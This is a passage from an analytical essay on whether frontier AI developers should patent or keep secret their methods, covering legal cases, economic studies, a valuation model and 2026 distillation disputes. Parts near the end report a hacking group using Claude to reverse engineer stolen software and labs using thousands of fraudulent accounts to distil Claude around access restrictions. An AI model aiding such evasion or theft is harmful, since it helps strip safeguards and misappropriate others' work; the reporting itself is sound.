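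The economist Ivan Png used these differences in timing in *Secrecy and Patents*, which also contains the model of mixed protection described earlier. He scored each state's law from 0 to 1 on six points, such as how long an owner has to sue and how large the damages can be. California's score rose from 0.22 to 0.47 when it adopted the Act in 1985. In Pennsylvania and Arkansas, the Act slightly weakened the protection that judges had already created. Png then gave each manufacturer in his sample an average score based on the states where it did its research, so two companies in the same industry could gain different amounts of protection in the same year.

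This design could mislead if states strengthened their secrecy laws because local companies were turning to secrecy anyway. Png therefore also looked at whether each state had adopted three unrelated uniform laws at about the same time. Some legislatures tend to adopt uniform laws, and their decision to adopt the one on secrecy probably had little to do with local inventors. Png used only the part of the change in secrecy law that adoption of the other three laws could predict. This method works as long as those three laws did not themselves affect patenting.

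Png found that the Act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year. The effect shrank in later years. This fits his theory, because a company can quickly decide to keep an invention secret but needs longer to develop and patent the extra products the theory predicts.

The drop was larger at companies that spent more on research, earned higher margins, or worked in states reluctant to enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Frontier developers resemble these companies because they spend enormous amounts on research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements. But California's Act has protected them since they began, and the federal one for nearly as long, so they can't expect a similar gain. The finding that still applies to them is that companies move inventions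 from patents to secrecy when the law makes secrecy more attractive, and can do so within a year.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *Want More Innovation*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers behind a more recent study, says that firms under stronger secrecy law used more secrets and also introduced more new ingredients that they disclosed, but "didn't patent less". This could be the long-run pattern in Png's theory. It could also mean that companies selling products with listed ingredients have less freedom to choose between patents and secrecy than manufacturers of machines or electronics.

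The results also depend on which part of secrecy law changes. Judges in some states have adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It lets a company stop a former employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably involve using the company's secrets, even though the employee has taken nothing. Png notes that studies of this doctrine have found both more and less patenting, depending on the sample and how the researchers coded the law. Contigiani and colleagues found that it reduced innovation by the inventors it covered. This doctrine and a law against stealing information may both count as stronger secrecy, but only the doctrine makes it harder for honest employees to take what they know to another company. California's courts have rejected the doctrine, so engineers at frontier developers there can usually leave for a competitor as long as they take no secrets.

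### Secrecy inside the company

A company that fears theft may hide information from its own staff, as the bakery behind Thomas's English Muffins did with its recipe. If the law deters theft, the company can be more open internally. Science 2.0's *States Boost Innovation By Increasing Trade Secret Protection* (2026) reported in November on a study that tests this idea. The researchers used patent data from 783 high-tech companies between 1976 and 2017 to map how much inventors at each company worked in separate groups. They then compared companies in states that had adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act with competitors in other states.

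After a state strengthened its trade secrecy law, the separation between groups of inventors fell by a little over 4%, and the influence of the companies' inventions on later technology rose by nearly 16%. Recently hired inventors accounted for most of the new links between groups, while the position of long-serving inventors hardly changed.

The main weakness is that the researchers could only see inventions that companies patented, and if Png is right, the same law led companies to patent much less. If a company stopped patenting its minor inventions but kept patenting its important ones, its remaining patents would look more influential on average, even if its research had not improved. The map of who worked with whom could also change, even if actual collaboration had not.

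*Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* avoids this problem by measuring openness without patents, as the share of a company's sites connected to its central management software. It finds that companies connected more of their sites after their state adopted the Act, especially if they had more to lose from a leak. Connecting a warehouse to a database is very different from letting researchers read each other's work, but the two studies used very different data and their results point in the same direction.

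It is less clear that better legal protection would open up a frontier developer in this way. A lawsuit can deter an engineer who plans to take files to a local competitor, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Developers also restrict access to their models to prevent misuse. For both reasons, they would probably keep many of their internal barriers however strong trade secret law became.

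### Does secrecy spread to other kinds of disclosure?

Outsiders need more than technical descriptions to judge whether a model is safe, so it matters whether a company that hides its inventions also discloses less about everything else. The best evidence on this question comes from research on what companies tell investors.

Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, identified American companies that relied on trade secrets, partly by searching annual reports for references to them. He also compared companies before and after their states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy released less information that could help a competitor. They partly offset this by volunteering more information of other kinds, but investors still knew less overall.

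American companies report how much they sell to their major customers, but have some freedom over whether to name them. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) found in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* that companies became less likely to give the names after courts in their home state accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. By giving companies more protection, the doctrine can make leaving the names out more effective. If a competitor can no longer learn who the customers are by hiring a salesperson, the annual report becomes the main way to find out.

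Both studies suggest that when firms become more secretive, they mainly withhold information that a competitor could use. Frontier developers would therefore probably stop publishing the details of their training methods early on, but they might continue to publish general statements about their safety work, or even publish more of them. It is harder to predict whether they would publish safety test results. A report that a model can help with dangerous tasks gives competitors some idea of its abilities, but it may also embarrass the company, and neither study separates these two motives for secrecy. Both studies also cover listed companies, which must report to investors regularly and can decide only how much to include. A developer without public shareholders can choose not to report at all, unless another law requires it.

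### What hidden inventions cost everyone else

It is hard to measure what other inventors lose when companies choose secrecy, because researchers normally cannot see what a company has hidden. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) uses a case in which the secrets were later released. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered thousands of applicants to keep their inventions secret, and it lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Historians can therefore look up inventions that only the government and the inventor's company were allowed to know about at the time.

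Gross compared fields where the office had issued many secrecy orders, such as radar and synthetic materials, with fields where it had issued few. He found that later inventors built less on the hidden inventions, and that companies moved their own inventive work away from the fields with many orders. The orders also made it harder to turn inventions into products, but that effect does not carry over to frontier developers, because they can sell access to a model while keeping its training method secret. Companies that choose secrecy will also tend to hide the inventions that are easiest to hide, whereas the office imposed wartime secrecy without regard to how easily an invention could be hidden.

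Congress later moved in the other direction with the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, which introduced the 18-month publication rule. Before that, the public saw nothing until the office granted the patent, which often took years longer. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which European offices already published at 18 months. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. The paper also found signs that fewer companies were duplicating each other's work, and that companies in fields with long delays before a grant increased their research spending.

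Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since inventors and examiners sometimes cite a patent that did not influence the invention. The comparison with Europe helps account for general changes in citation habits in a technical field, which should have affected both versions of the patent. The result suggests that delaying an invention's publication by even a year or two slows other people's work. For AI, the size of the loss depends on how much researchers learn from patents.

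Small inventors were less worried about early publication in practice than when they warned Congress that it would let large companies copy them. Techdirt's *Study Confirms That Revealing Secrets, Rather Than Hoarding Info, Is Good* (2015) describes a study of patent applications filed from 1995 to 2005. About 85% of inventors who sought protection only in the United States accepted publication before the grant, although they could have asked the patent office to wait. Individuals and small companies accepted it too. Publication is the default, which probably raised the figure. The study also covers only inventors who applied for a patent, so it leaves out anyone who disliked publication enough to choose secrecy.

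*Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) examines what happened after a reform made information about patent applications widely available. Some companies relied more on secrecy, while others began to patent more. Companies also cooperated more and charged higher markups. The share of patents on inventions that did not disrupt existing technology rose substantially, which is roughly what Anton and Yao's theory predicts. But patent counts don't show how many disruptive inventions companies kept secret, so the rise could also mean that companies had become less inventive.

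If early publication does push major inventions into secrecy, a government that requires more detail in patents could learn more about small advances and less about large ones, and weaker patents would make this worse.

Weaker patents can also help later inventors. Acikalin and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Galasso and Schankerman found that after a court struck down a large company's patent, small companies produced more inventions that built on it. The patent was already public, so the small companies could read the description and were now free to use the idea. When companies stop applying for patents because they expect them to fail, later inventors are also free to use the ideas but have no published description to work from.

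### When a secret becomes easier to uncover

Png's study and the research on *Alice* concern changes in the law, whereas the economic historian Petra Moser studied a change in technology. Her *Innovation without Patents* (2012) uses the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which list exhibits by thousands of inventors, whether or not the inventions were patented. Moser matched the exhibits with patent records to work out the share of inventions in each industry that had a patent. Patent data alone cannot show this share because they leave out inventions that their owners kept secret.

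In the mid-nineteenth century, chemists could often rely on secrecy because a competitor who bought a dye could not easily tell what was in it. It was easier to learn how a machine worked by taking it apart. Then analytical chemistry improved, and in 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table. Moser compared chemicals with manufacturing machinery before and after these advances and found that inventors patented a growing share of chemicals. She concluded that they turned to patents because competitors had become better at identifying a product's ingredients.

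Png objects that the periodic table also gave chemists a standard way to describe their inventions, which made chemical patents easier to write. Patenting could have increased for that reason even if secrets had been as safe as before. Moser's comparison with machinery rules out changes that affected all inventors, such as lower fees, but it cannot separate the periodic table's effect on secrecy from its effect on writing patents.

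This difficulty matters for AI, because AI may also affect patents and secrecy together. Tools that help a competitor work out how a model was made would give developers a reason to patent more. But if the same tools also made a training method look obvious to a patent examiner, the developer might lose its secret and be unable to get a patent. Science made nineteenth-century chemists' secrets less safe but also made their inventions easier to patent, so they did not face that problem.

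## Does AI weaken patents?

In the model of a firm's choice, patent strength, s, is the share of the profit from exclusivity that a patent preserves. AI could lower s by leading patent offices and courts to reject more patents, or by helping competitors find more ways around the patents that survive. The effect depends on the invention, because some of these problems affect patents on AI itself, while others affect patents on drugs, materials or machines that people invented with AI's help.

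### Obvious to whom?

An invention can't be patented if it would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its field, an imaginary researcher who is supposed to resemble real ones. If most researchers in the field work with AI, the imaginary one presumably does too, and will find more inventions obvious.

The law professor Ryan Abbott took this argument to its conclusion in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). As long as AI only helps researchers, he thinks examiners should imagine a skilled person who uses it. Once machines that can invent become the standard way of doing research in a field, he thinks examiners should ask whether such a machine would have found the invention easily. The bar for a patent then rises each time the machines improve, until everything is obvious to them and nobody can get one.

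Examiners would find this test hard to apply. They could give a current model the problem and see whether it produces the invention, but the model's training data may have included a description of the invention, and a good description of the problem can reveal much of the solution. The test also depends on which tools count as ordinary. If a frontier developer invents something with a model that nobody else has, the invention may still not be obvious to researchers who have only public models.

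In *AI Advancements May Soon Diminish The Value Of Many Patents*, patent attorney Akhlaghi (2025) argues that the bar for getting a patent is already rising. Akhlaghi expects small improvements to become harder to patent while breakthroughs keep their protection. The article relies on a decision from the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, but that decision gives the prediction little support.

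The case, *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (Federal Circuit, 2025), concerned three patents on detecting irregular heartbeats with devices such as smartwatches. An optical sensor follows the wearer's pulse, and if the pulse looks abnormal, the wearer records an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity. Some of the patent claims added that a machine learning algorithm would do the detecting, without specifying what kind. Apple pointed to a 1997 paper that used machine learning to classify heartbeats from ECGs, a 2012 paper that used it to reduce false alarms in intensive care, and an earlier patent application for a wrist monitor with both sensors. AliveCor replied that the two papers did not use machine learning in the way its patents did. The court answered that a skilled person "is not an automaton" and would have thought of using the technique on other heart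 data.

The AI in this case was part of the invention. The judges did not consider whether the skilled person would have had AI's help in inventing it, and they accepted that this person didn't need advanced knowledge of machine learning. *AliveCor* therefore shows that adding unspecified machine learning to a familiar task may not earn a patent, but Abbott's argument remains a prediction.

Better AI would weaken only new patents in this way, because courts judge obviousness as of the date of the application. A model released in 2027 cannot make an invention in a 2020 application obvious.

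### Machine-written prior art

Only information that was public before the application counts as prior art, so an inventor who describes an idea to a chatbot may still be able to patent it. According to the National Law Review, this depends on whether the description became available outside a confidential relationship. The same reasoning suggests that a machine-written description can count as prior art once somebody publishes it. If so, anyone could generate millions of chemical structures or designs and put them online to block later patents on them.

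A publication should defeat a claim to novelty only if a skilled person could use it to make the invention. In Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lisa Ouellette, Victoria Fang and Nicholas Ouellette worry that examiners won't have time to check this and will wrongly refuse patents because of AI-generated documents that "do not actually disclose those inventions". They also expect examiners to grant more patents with poor descriptions. In most technical fields in 2018, examiners' first responses rejected at least some claims as obvious in 70–80% of applications, but only about 5% drew any objection to the quality of the description.

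Patents themselves can have the same blocking effect. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) discusses a study in *Science* by Freilich and Rai, who examined patents granted to more than 100 AI drug companies. They concluded that these companies were patenting molecules too early, and that the industry would abandon some potentially useful drugs as a result. A company that wants to develop an abandoned molecule cannot easily get a new patent on it, because the old patent has already made it public. IPKat's reviewer rejects the conclusion and thinks the study misunderstands how drug patents work. Drug companies have always filed years before they know whether a molecule will help patients, so early filing alone does not show that AI has changed anything.

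The study is some evidence against the claim that AI weakens patents, since the companies in it did obtain them. Duke Law's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025) describes Rai's concern that AI produces speculative ideas so quickly that patents on them escape proper scrutiny and deter other researchers. A patent that escaped scrutiny may be more likely to fail in court. AI could therefore increase the number of patents while lowering their average strength.

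### Who is the inventor?

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor on two patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit confirmed that an inventor must be human, but it did not decide what happens when a person and an AI system both contribute to an invention.

The Patent Office has changed its approach to that question. In February 2024, it required a person to have contributed significantly to the invention, as judged by a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. Akhlaghi explains that giving an AI system a problem did not meet this test, but writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could. New guidance in November 2025 treats AI only as a tool, however central its role in the invention. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares AI's status to that of a centrifuge. Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery*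 (2026) explains that AI-assisted inventions no longer have a separate standard.

An applicant may now find it easier to patent such an invention, but the guidance doesn't bind the courts. A person must still have conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite and complete idea of it. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* warns that if the AI system supplied an essential part of the idea, the person named on the patent may not have conceived all of it. The owner could not correct this by adding the AI system as an inventor, so the patent would be invalid. The firm predicts more secrecy and less disclosure, and proposes letting companies apply without naming an inventor.

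Courts have not tested this danger much. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Lawyers Are Shields Protecting Inventions From AI Misuse* noted in May 2026 that litigation had not fully settled the limits of AI inventorship. The risk varies by product. Fenwick's *Some AI-Discovered Drugs Carry More IP Risks Than Others* considers antibodies and other proteins more exposed than small-molecule drugs. Making a protein that an AI system has proposed can be fairly routine, but chemists often have to work out how to make a small molecule, so they contribute more to the invention.

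Companies can reduce the risk by recording what their staff decided and why. If the patent on a molecule looks doubtful, Sterne Kessler suggests patenting what people developed afterward, such as a combination with another drug or a formulation that helps the body absorb it. These patents are narrower, so a competitor could more easily sell the same molecule in another form. A frontier developer whose AI agents propose and test a new training method would face the same uncertainty about who invented it, and might have no equivalent of a drug formulation to patent instead.

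### Are AI methods eligible for patents?

The 2014 *Alice* ruling put many software patents at risk. In April 2025, the Federal Circuit applied the *Alice* test to machine learning patents for the first time, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Recentive had sued Fox over patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to draw up network maps, which set out what a broadcaster shows in each area and when. A trial court dismissed the case.

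Recentive argued that its models were special because they were trained repeatedly and adjusted as circumstances changed. The appeals court disagreed. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit Machine Learning Patents Ineligible in Recentive Analytics* explains that the judges saw this as how machine learning works, and that applying established methods to a new kind of data did not make them patent-eligible either. However, Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 23, 2025* notes that the court limited its holding to patents that use generic machine learning on a new kind of data and disclose no improvement to the models themselves.

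That exception matters to frontier developers because their most valuable inventions are usually improvements to models. Five months later, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, the Patent Office's appeals panel found DeepMind's training method eligible for this reason, and the office told its examiners to follow the ruling. But courts do not have to follow the examiners' manual when they decide whether a patent survives a challenge. If the office is more generous than the courts, companies will obtain more AI patents, and more of those patents will fail when challenged. A rise in grants would then be a poor sign of how strong the patents are.

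Court decisions on patent eligibility in the second half of 2026 were mixed. In July, the Federal Circuit revived part of a case against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*). In September, it overturned a ruling that claims on calculating profitability were eligible (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In October, it ruled against a method of treating patients with remote devices (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Dismissal Over Method for Treating Patients*). These inventions are very different from training a frontier model, so the rulings are only an indirect guide.

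Neither the Supreme Court nor Congress had settled the matter. On 16 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). In July, as the Senate Judiciary Committee prepared to examine the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, Osenga (2026) wrote in *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* that Congress could repair the law. The bill would replace judge-made exclusions with a shorter list, which would improve the chances of many software and AI patents.

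Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, links *Recentive* to a wider move towards trade secrets, citing a 25% rise in trade secret lawsuits within a year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. But that rise came about eight years before *Recentive*, when the Act had just given companies a new way to sue in federal court, so we can learn little from it about the effect of weaker AI patents.

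### Designing around a published patent

A patent covers only what its claims describe, so competitors can learn from it how the invention works and look for a version that falls outside the claims. AI could make this much faster. A company could give a model a newly published drug patent and ask for molecules that act on the same biological target but fall outside the claims. The company could then screen the suggestions on a computer and apply for patents on the best ones.

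The patent attorney Gene Quinn raised this concern in two articles for IPWatchdog, a trade publication for the patent industry. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (October 2026), Quinn warned that AI might help to deliver new medicines but weaken the economic foundation for discovering them. *AI and Drug Patents* (November 2026) describes "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse published inventions and pursue related drugs and patents of their own.

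The earlier model gives an idea of how much designing around patents could matter. Suppose a patent is certain to survive in court (s = 1), but competitors find a way around such patents at a rate of 5% a year. In the base case, the patent's value falls from about 865 to 633, the same as if s had dropped to 0.73. That is just below 0.77, the point at which patenting becomes worthwhile. At a rate of 2%, the equivalent s is 0.88, so the firm should still apply. Unlike a tougher obviousness test, designing around also threatens patents that companies already hold.

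The calculation leaves out clinical trials, which also protect drugs from competition. A competitor with a different molecule must still show in trials that the molecule is safe and works. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares these trials to a slow toll booth that holds up a Ferrari as long as a Toyota. AI produces more candidates, but they must still wait for trials. Some fast followers, however, have advantages in trials that do not depend on AI. Fierce Biotech's *How did they get there first* cites estimates that Chinese biotechnology companies recruit trial patients two to three times as fast as American ones, and that trials in China cost 50–60% less.

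A frontier developer has no such protection, because a competitor with enough computing power can test an alternative training method without recruiting patients or waiting for a regulator. If AI makes it easy to design around patents, it could therefore weaken AI patents sooner than drug patents.

Competitors can learn about a company from its patents without copying the inventions. IPWatchdog's *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, published in August 2026, argues that AI can combine a company's patents with its job advertisements, research papers and investments. The results might show which projects the company has abandoned, what it will sell in a few years, which technical problems it is stuck on and which engineers are worth hiring away. The article advises companies to reconsider whether to patent inventions that are hard to reverse engineer. Revealing this information doesn't reduce s,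 but it also makes patenting less attractive than secrecy. In the base case, if the revealed information costs the firm 50, s must reach 0.83 before a patent beats secrecy.

Many of IPWatchdog's readers own patents or work with them, and the August article gives no example of a company that suffered such a loss. One reader, Paul Morgan, commented that Japanese companies were already studying patents this way nearly 50 years ago to design around inventions. AI has made an old practice cheaper, but nobody has measured by how much.

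Some companies are nevertheless acting on the concern. Fierce Biotech describes a lawyer who coaches biotechnology companies to hide parts of their research or even mislead competitors. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) advises drug companies to explain how to make and use a compound but to leave out details of the AI model that this doesn't require. If other companies follow that advice, patents will reveal less about AI methods even if their number stays the same.

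### How AI helps patent holders

AI also makes patents cheaper to obtain. In the earlier example, an invention that earned 10 a year was worth about 11 more with a patent than with secrecy, but the patent cost 20 more, so the firm kept it secret. If AI drafting cuts the extra cost to 10, the firm should apply. Most of the additional patents would be on modest inventions. AI drafting can also lower the patents' quality because, as Bloomberg Government points out, long machine-written text may obscure what the inventor contributed.

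The inventor can use AI to look for alternatives before a competitor does, and claim those as well. Patent law limits this tactic. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies because Amgen had not explained how to make all of them. AI might loosen that limit. Alex Lee, in an article for a New York University law journal, imagines software that perfectly predicts how proteins fold and interact. With it, a skilled reader might be able to make the whole class from a short description, so a broad claim could be valid. But better tools could also make the same antibodies more obvious, which counts against a patent.

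Better prior art searches help both patent owners and challengers. An applicant who finds a conflicting document early can narrow the claims and get a patent that is more likely to survive. A company accused of infringement can use the same search to attack the patent. Owners may gain more from tools that compare their claims with competitors' products, manuals and public code, since a patent is worth little if nobody notices the infringement. These tools will work poorly for training methods, which leave little for an outsider to inspect. Written Description lists this difficulty among the reasons to keep AI algorithms secret.

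Policy changes unrelated to AI could outweigh all of this. A judge at the US International Trade Commission rejected Apple's arguments that AliveCor's patents were obvious, partly because of unusual praise for AliveCor's technology, but Apple later defeated the patents before a Patent Office board. Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP 2026* describes rules proposed in October 2025 that would make companies using that board give up more of their right to challenge a patent elsewhere. If the rules led to fewer challenges, s would rise.

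### Which patents have become weaker?

| Possible cause | Inventions most exposed | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Familiar machine learning applied to a new task | Court rulings, though the Patent Office is more lenient |
| Inventorship | Molecules and methods that AI found with little human input | A clear rule where AI is the only inventor; few tests of mixed cases |
| Non-obviousness | Small improvements within reach of ordinary researchers using AI | Predictions; *AliveCor* concerned a different question |
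| Machine-written prior art | Large families of similar compounds or designs | Warnings, and a disputed study of drug patents |
| Designing around | Inventions with many close substitutes | Plausible arguments and some cautious companies, but no measurements |

Only the eligibility rulings have clearly reduced the value of existing patents, and that was because judges applied an older rule to AI, not because anybody used AI to defeat a patent. The patent market as a whole shows no collapse. *US patent headwinds driving trade secret shift, foreign enforcement* (Ritti, 2026) describes a Cornerstone Research report which found that two decades of legal reform had not made patents less valuable, even though innovators increasingly protect AI systems and algorithms as trade secrets. The law firm Finnegan reports that Chinese inventors published more families of generative AI patents in 2024 and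 2025 than in the previous ten years. Companies evidently still consider patents worth the cost, though they may be filing for defensive reasons rather than because they expect the patents to hold up.

For a frontier developer's training methods, s was probably already low because infringement is hard to detect. If the developer needs an s of 0.77 to prefer a patent and expects only 0.4, a further fall to 0.3 won't change its decision. AI is more likely to change the decision for inventions near the break-even point, such as features that customers can see and competitors can imitate. Even for these, the developer will choose secrecy only if it can still keep the invention secret.

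## Does AI-driven reverse engineering make secrets harder to keep?

AI can help competitors discover a company's secrets as well as find ways around its patents. In the model of a firm's choice, easier reverse engineering raises the discovery rate, h, which makes secrecy less valuable. A firm whose patents have weakened may therefore still do better with a patent than with a secret. Akhlaghi thinks easier reverse engineering could move companies from trade secrets towards patents.

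### The model with both changes

The table starts from the base case with a patent strength of 0.8. AI first weakens the patent, then makes the secret easier to discover.

| | Patent strength (s) | Discovery rate (h) | Value of patent | Value of secrecy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.8 | 5% | 692 | 667 | Patent |
| AI weakens the patent | 0.5 | 5% | 432 | 667 | Secrecy |
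| AI also exposes the secret | 0.5 | 20% | 432 | 333 | Patent |

The firm ends up patenting, as it did at the start, but its best option is now worth 432 instead of 692.

In general, a patent is the better choice when:

s × (r + h + d) > (r + d) / (1 − e^(−(r+d)T))

In the base case, the right-hand side is about 0.116. The left-hand side is 0.12, 0.075 and 0.15 in the first three rows of the table, respectively. With s at 0.5, the firm returns to patenting once h exceeds about 13%, meaning a secret lasts less than eight years on average. With s at 0.3, h has to exceed about 29%.

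These results change if inventions become obsolete faster. At a rate of 30% a year (d = 0.3), which may be more realistic for a method of training AI models, secrecy is worth more than a patent in all three rows, by 222 to 200, 222 to 125 and 167 to 125. The secret only has to last until something better replaces the method, and the later years of the patent are worth almost nothing.

The value of secrecy also depends on how long a competitor needs to release its own version after learning the secret. With a two-year delay, secrecy in the last row is worth about 454, which is more than the patent. If AI cuts the delay to six months, secrecy is worth only 366 and the patent is worth more. The two are equal at a delay of about 19 months. AI tools that help a competitor build faster can therefore make a patent the better choice even if they do nothing to uncover the secret.

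### What does it cost to copy an invention?

Long before AI, copying a product cost less than inventing it, but the cost was still substantial. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. These costs included building factories and starting production, which AI does not make much cheaper. Software needs no factory, so AI could reduce the cost of copying it much further.

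Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, defend the freedom to take manufactured goods apart because this is usually slow and expensive enough for the inventor to earn back the cost of the research first. Reverse engineering can harm innovation when it makes copying so quick and cheap that the inventor can't recover that cost. Boat builders, for example, could make a mould from a competitor's finished hull and produce identical hulls. When copying computer chips became too easy, Congress let chipmakers keep studying each other's circuits but required them to put original work into their own designs. By this reasoning, AI-assisted copying is harmful if it removes the inventor's head start, and a law could restrict the cheapest ways of copying without banning the study of products.

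Lawyers who write about trade secrets generally expect copying to get much cheaper. Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* says that work which once took specialists a long time now takes minutes with public AI models, but it gives no measurements. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026) considers "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. A company can imitate a product this way with fewer skilled programmers. It can also use the model to infer, from the parts of a product that customers see, how the hidden parts probably work. A program based on a wrong inference about the original code may still do the same job, in which case the owner loses customers even though nobody has learned its secret.

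Trade secrets face threats other than AI, as the best-known example, the Coca-Cola formula, shows. Akhlaghi wrote in March 2025 that nobody had replicated the formula and wondered how long it would stay secret once AI could taste. Early in 2026, according to the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a YouTuber called LabCoatz produced a "chemically identical" recipe after a year of work with borrowed laboratory equipment. The firm doubts that this will hurt Coca-Cola much, because people are attached to the brand.

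AI has also been used to reverse engineer a more technical product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Anthropic's model Claude throughout its operations. The group stole a software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse engineering the system. It recovered the system's architecture, hardware parts list and dependence on particular suppliers, along with details of a product the maker had not announced. Several days is fast, but the group started with stolen software that ordinary competitors would not have, and we don't know how long the work would have taken without AI.

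AI also creates new ways for secrets to leak. Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) reports that a California judge rejected a trade secret claim against OpenAI because the plaintiff had typed the secret into ChatGPT, and so had given it to a company with no duty to protect it. Users may not know which company receives their information. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, and that one of those customers, a Chinese technology company, exposed the full specifications of its flagship AI programme to an American competitor as a result.

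None of these cases gives a value for h. A rise from 5% to 20% is possible for some products, but it is still an assumption.

### Copying a model's abilities without its recipe

Competitors can copy an AI model without discovering how it works. In distillation, a developer sends many questions or tasks to one model, the "teacher", and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar answers. The student can become better at programming or reasoning, although its developer never sees the teacher's weights, training data or training methods. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, so some developers hide or summarise that reasoning.

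Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method "widely used and legitimate". The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

Distillation affects the choice between patents and secrecy differently from ordinary reverse engineering. A patent on the teacher's training method would seldom stop distillation, because the copier trains the student in another way. The original developer loses profit whether it chose a patent or a secret, so in the formulas distillation works like a higher obsolescence rate, d. Suppose that h stays at 5%, s is 0.5, and distillation ends the profit at a rate of 15% a year. The value of secrecy falls from 667 to 333, as it did when h rose to 20%. But the value of the patent also falls, from 432 to 199, so secrecy remains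 the better choice. If distillation is the main way that competitors copy AI models, cheaper copying gives developers little reason to return to patents.

A developer could instead try to patent what customers see the model do. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* suggests this as a possible response to distillation but warns that a broad claim to a function may fail in court, as the claims in *Recentive* did. It also warns that the detail needed to save such a claim may reveal things the company wanted to keep secret.

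The possible savings from distillation are large but hard to measure. Mondaq compares the more than $2 billion that GPT-5 reportedly cost to develop with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was partly distilled from its models. On those figures, imitation would cost 0.3% as much as the original, against 65% for the products that Mansfield and colleagues studied. But the $6 million covers only the computing power for additional training, not research, staff or earlier models. R1 also cannot be a copy of GPT-5, which came out months later.

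### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect training data. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had replied by publication.

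The numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the figures for five of them. The last column gives a daily average because the periods differ.

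| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

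These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company competes with the developers it accuses. The counts measure how much data the developers collected, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these. It also warns that a distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards against misuse.

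The US government has repeated and extended the accusations. In April, the White House science and technology office accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). US officials linked the alleged distillation to Moonshot's new Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot collected answers mostly from Anthropic's Opus models, and only one distillation case involved Fable.

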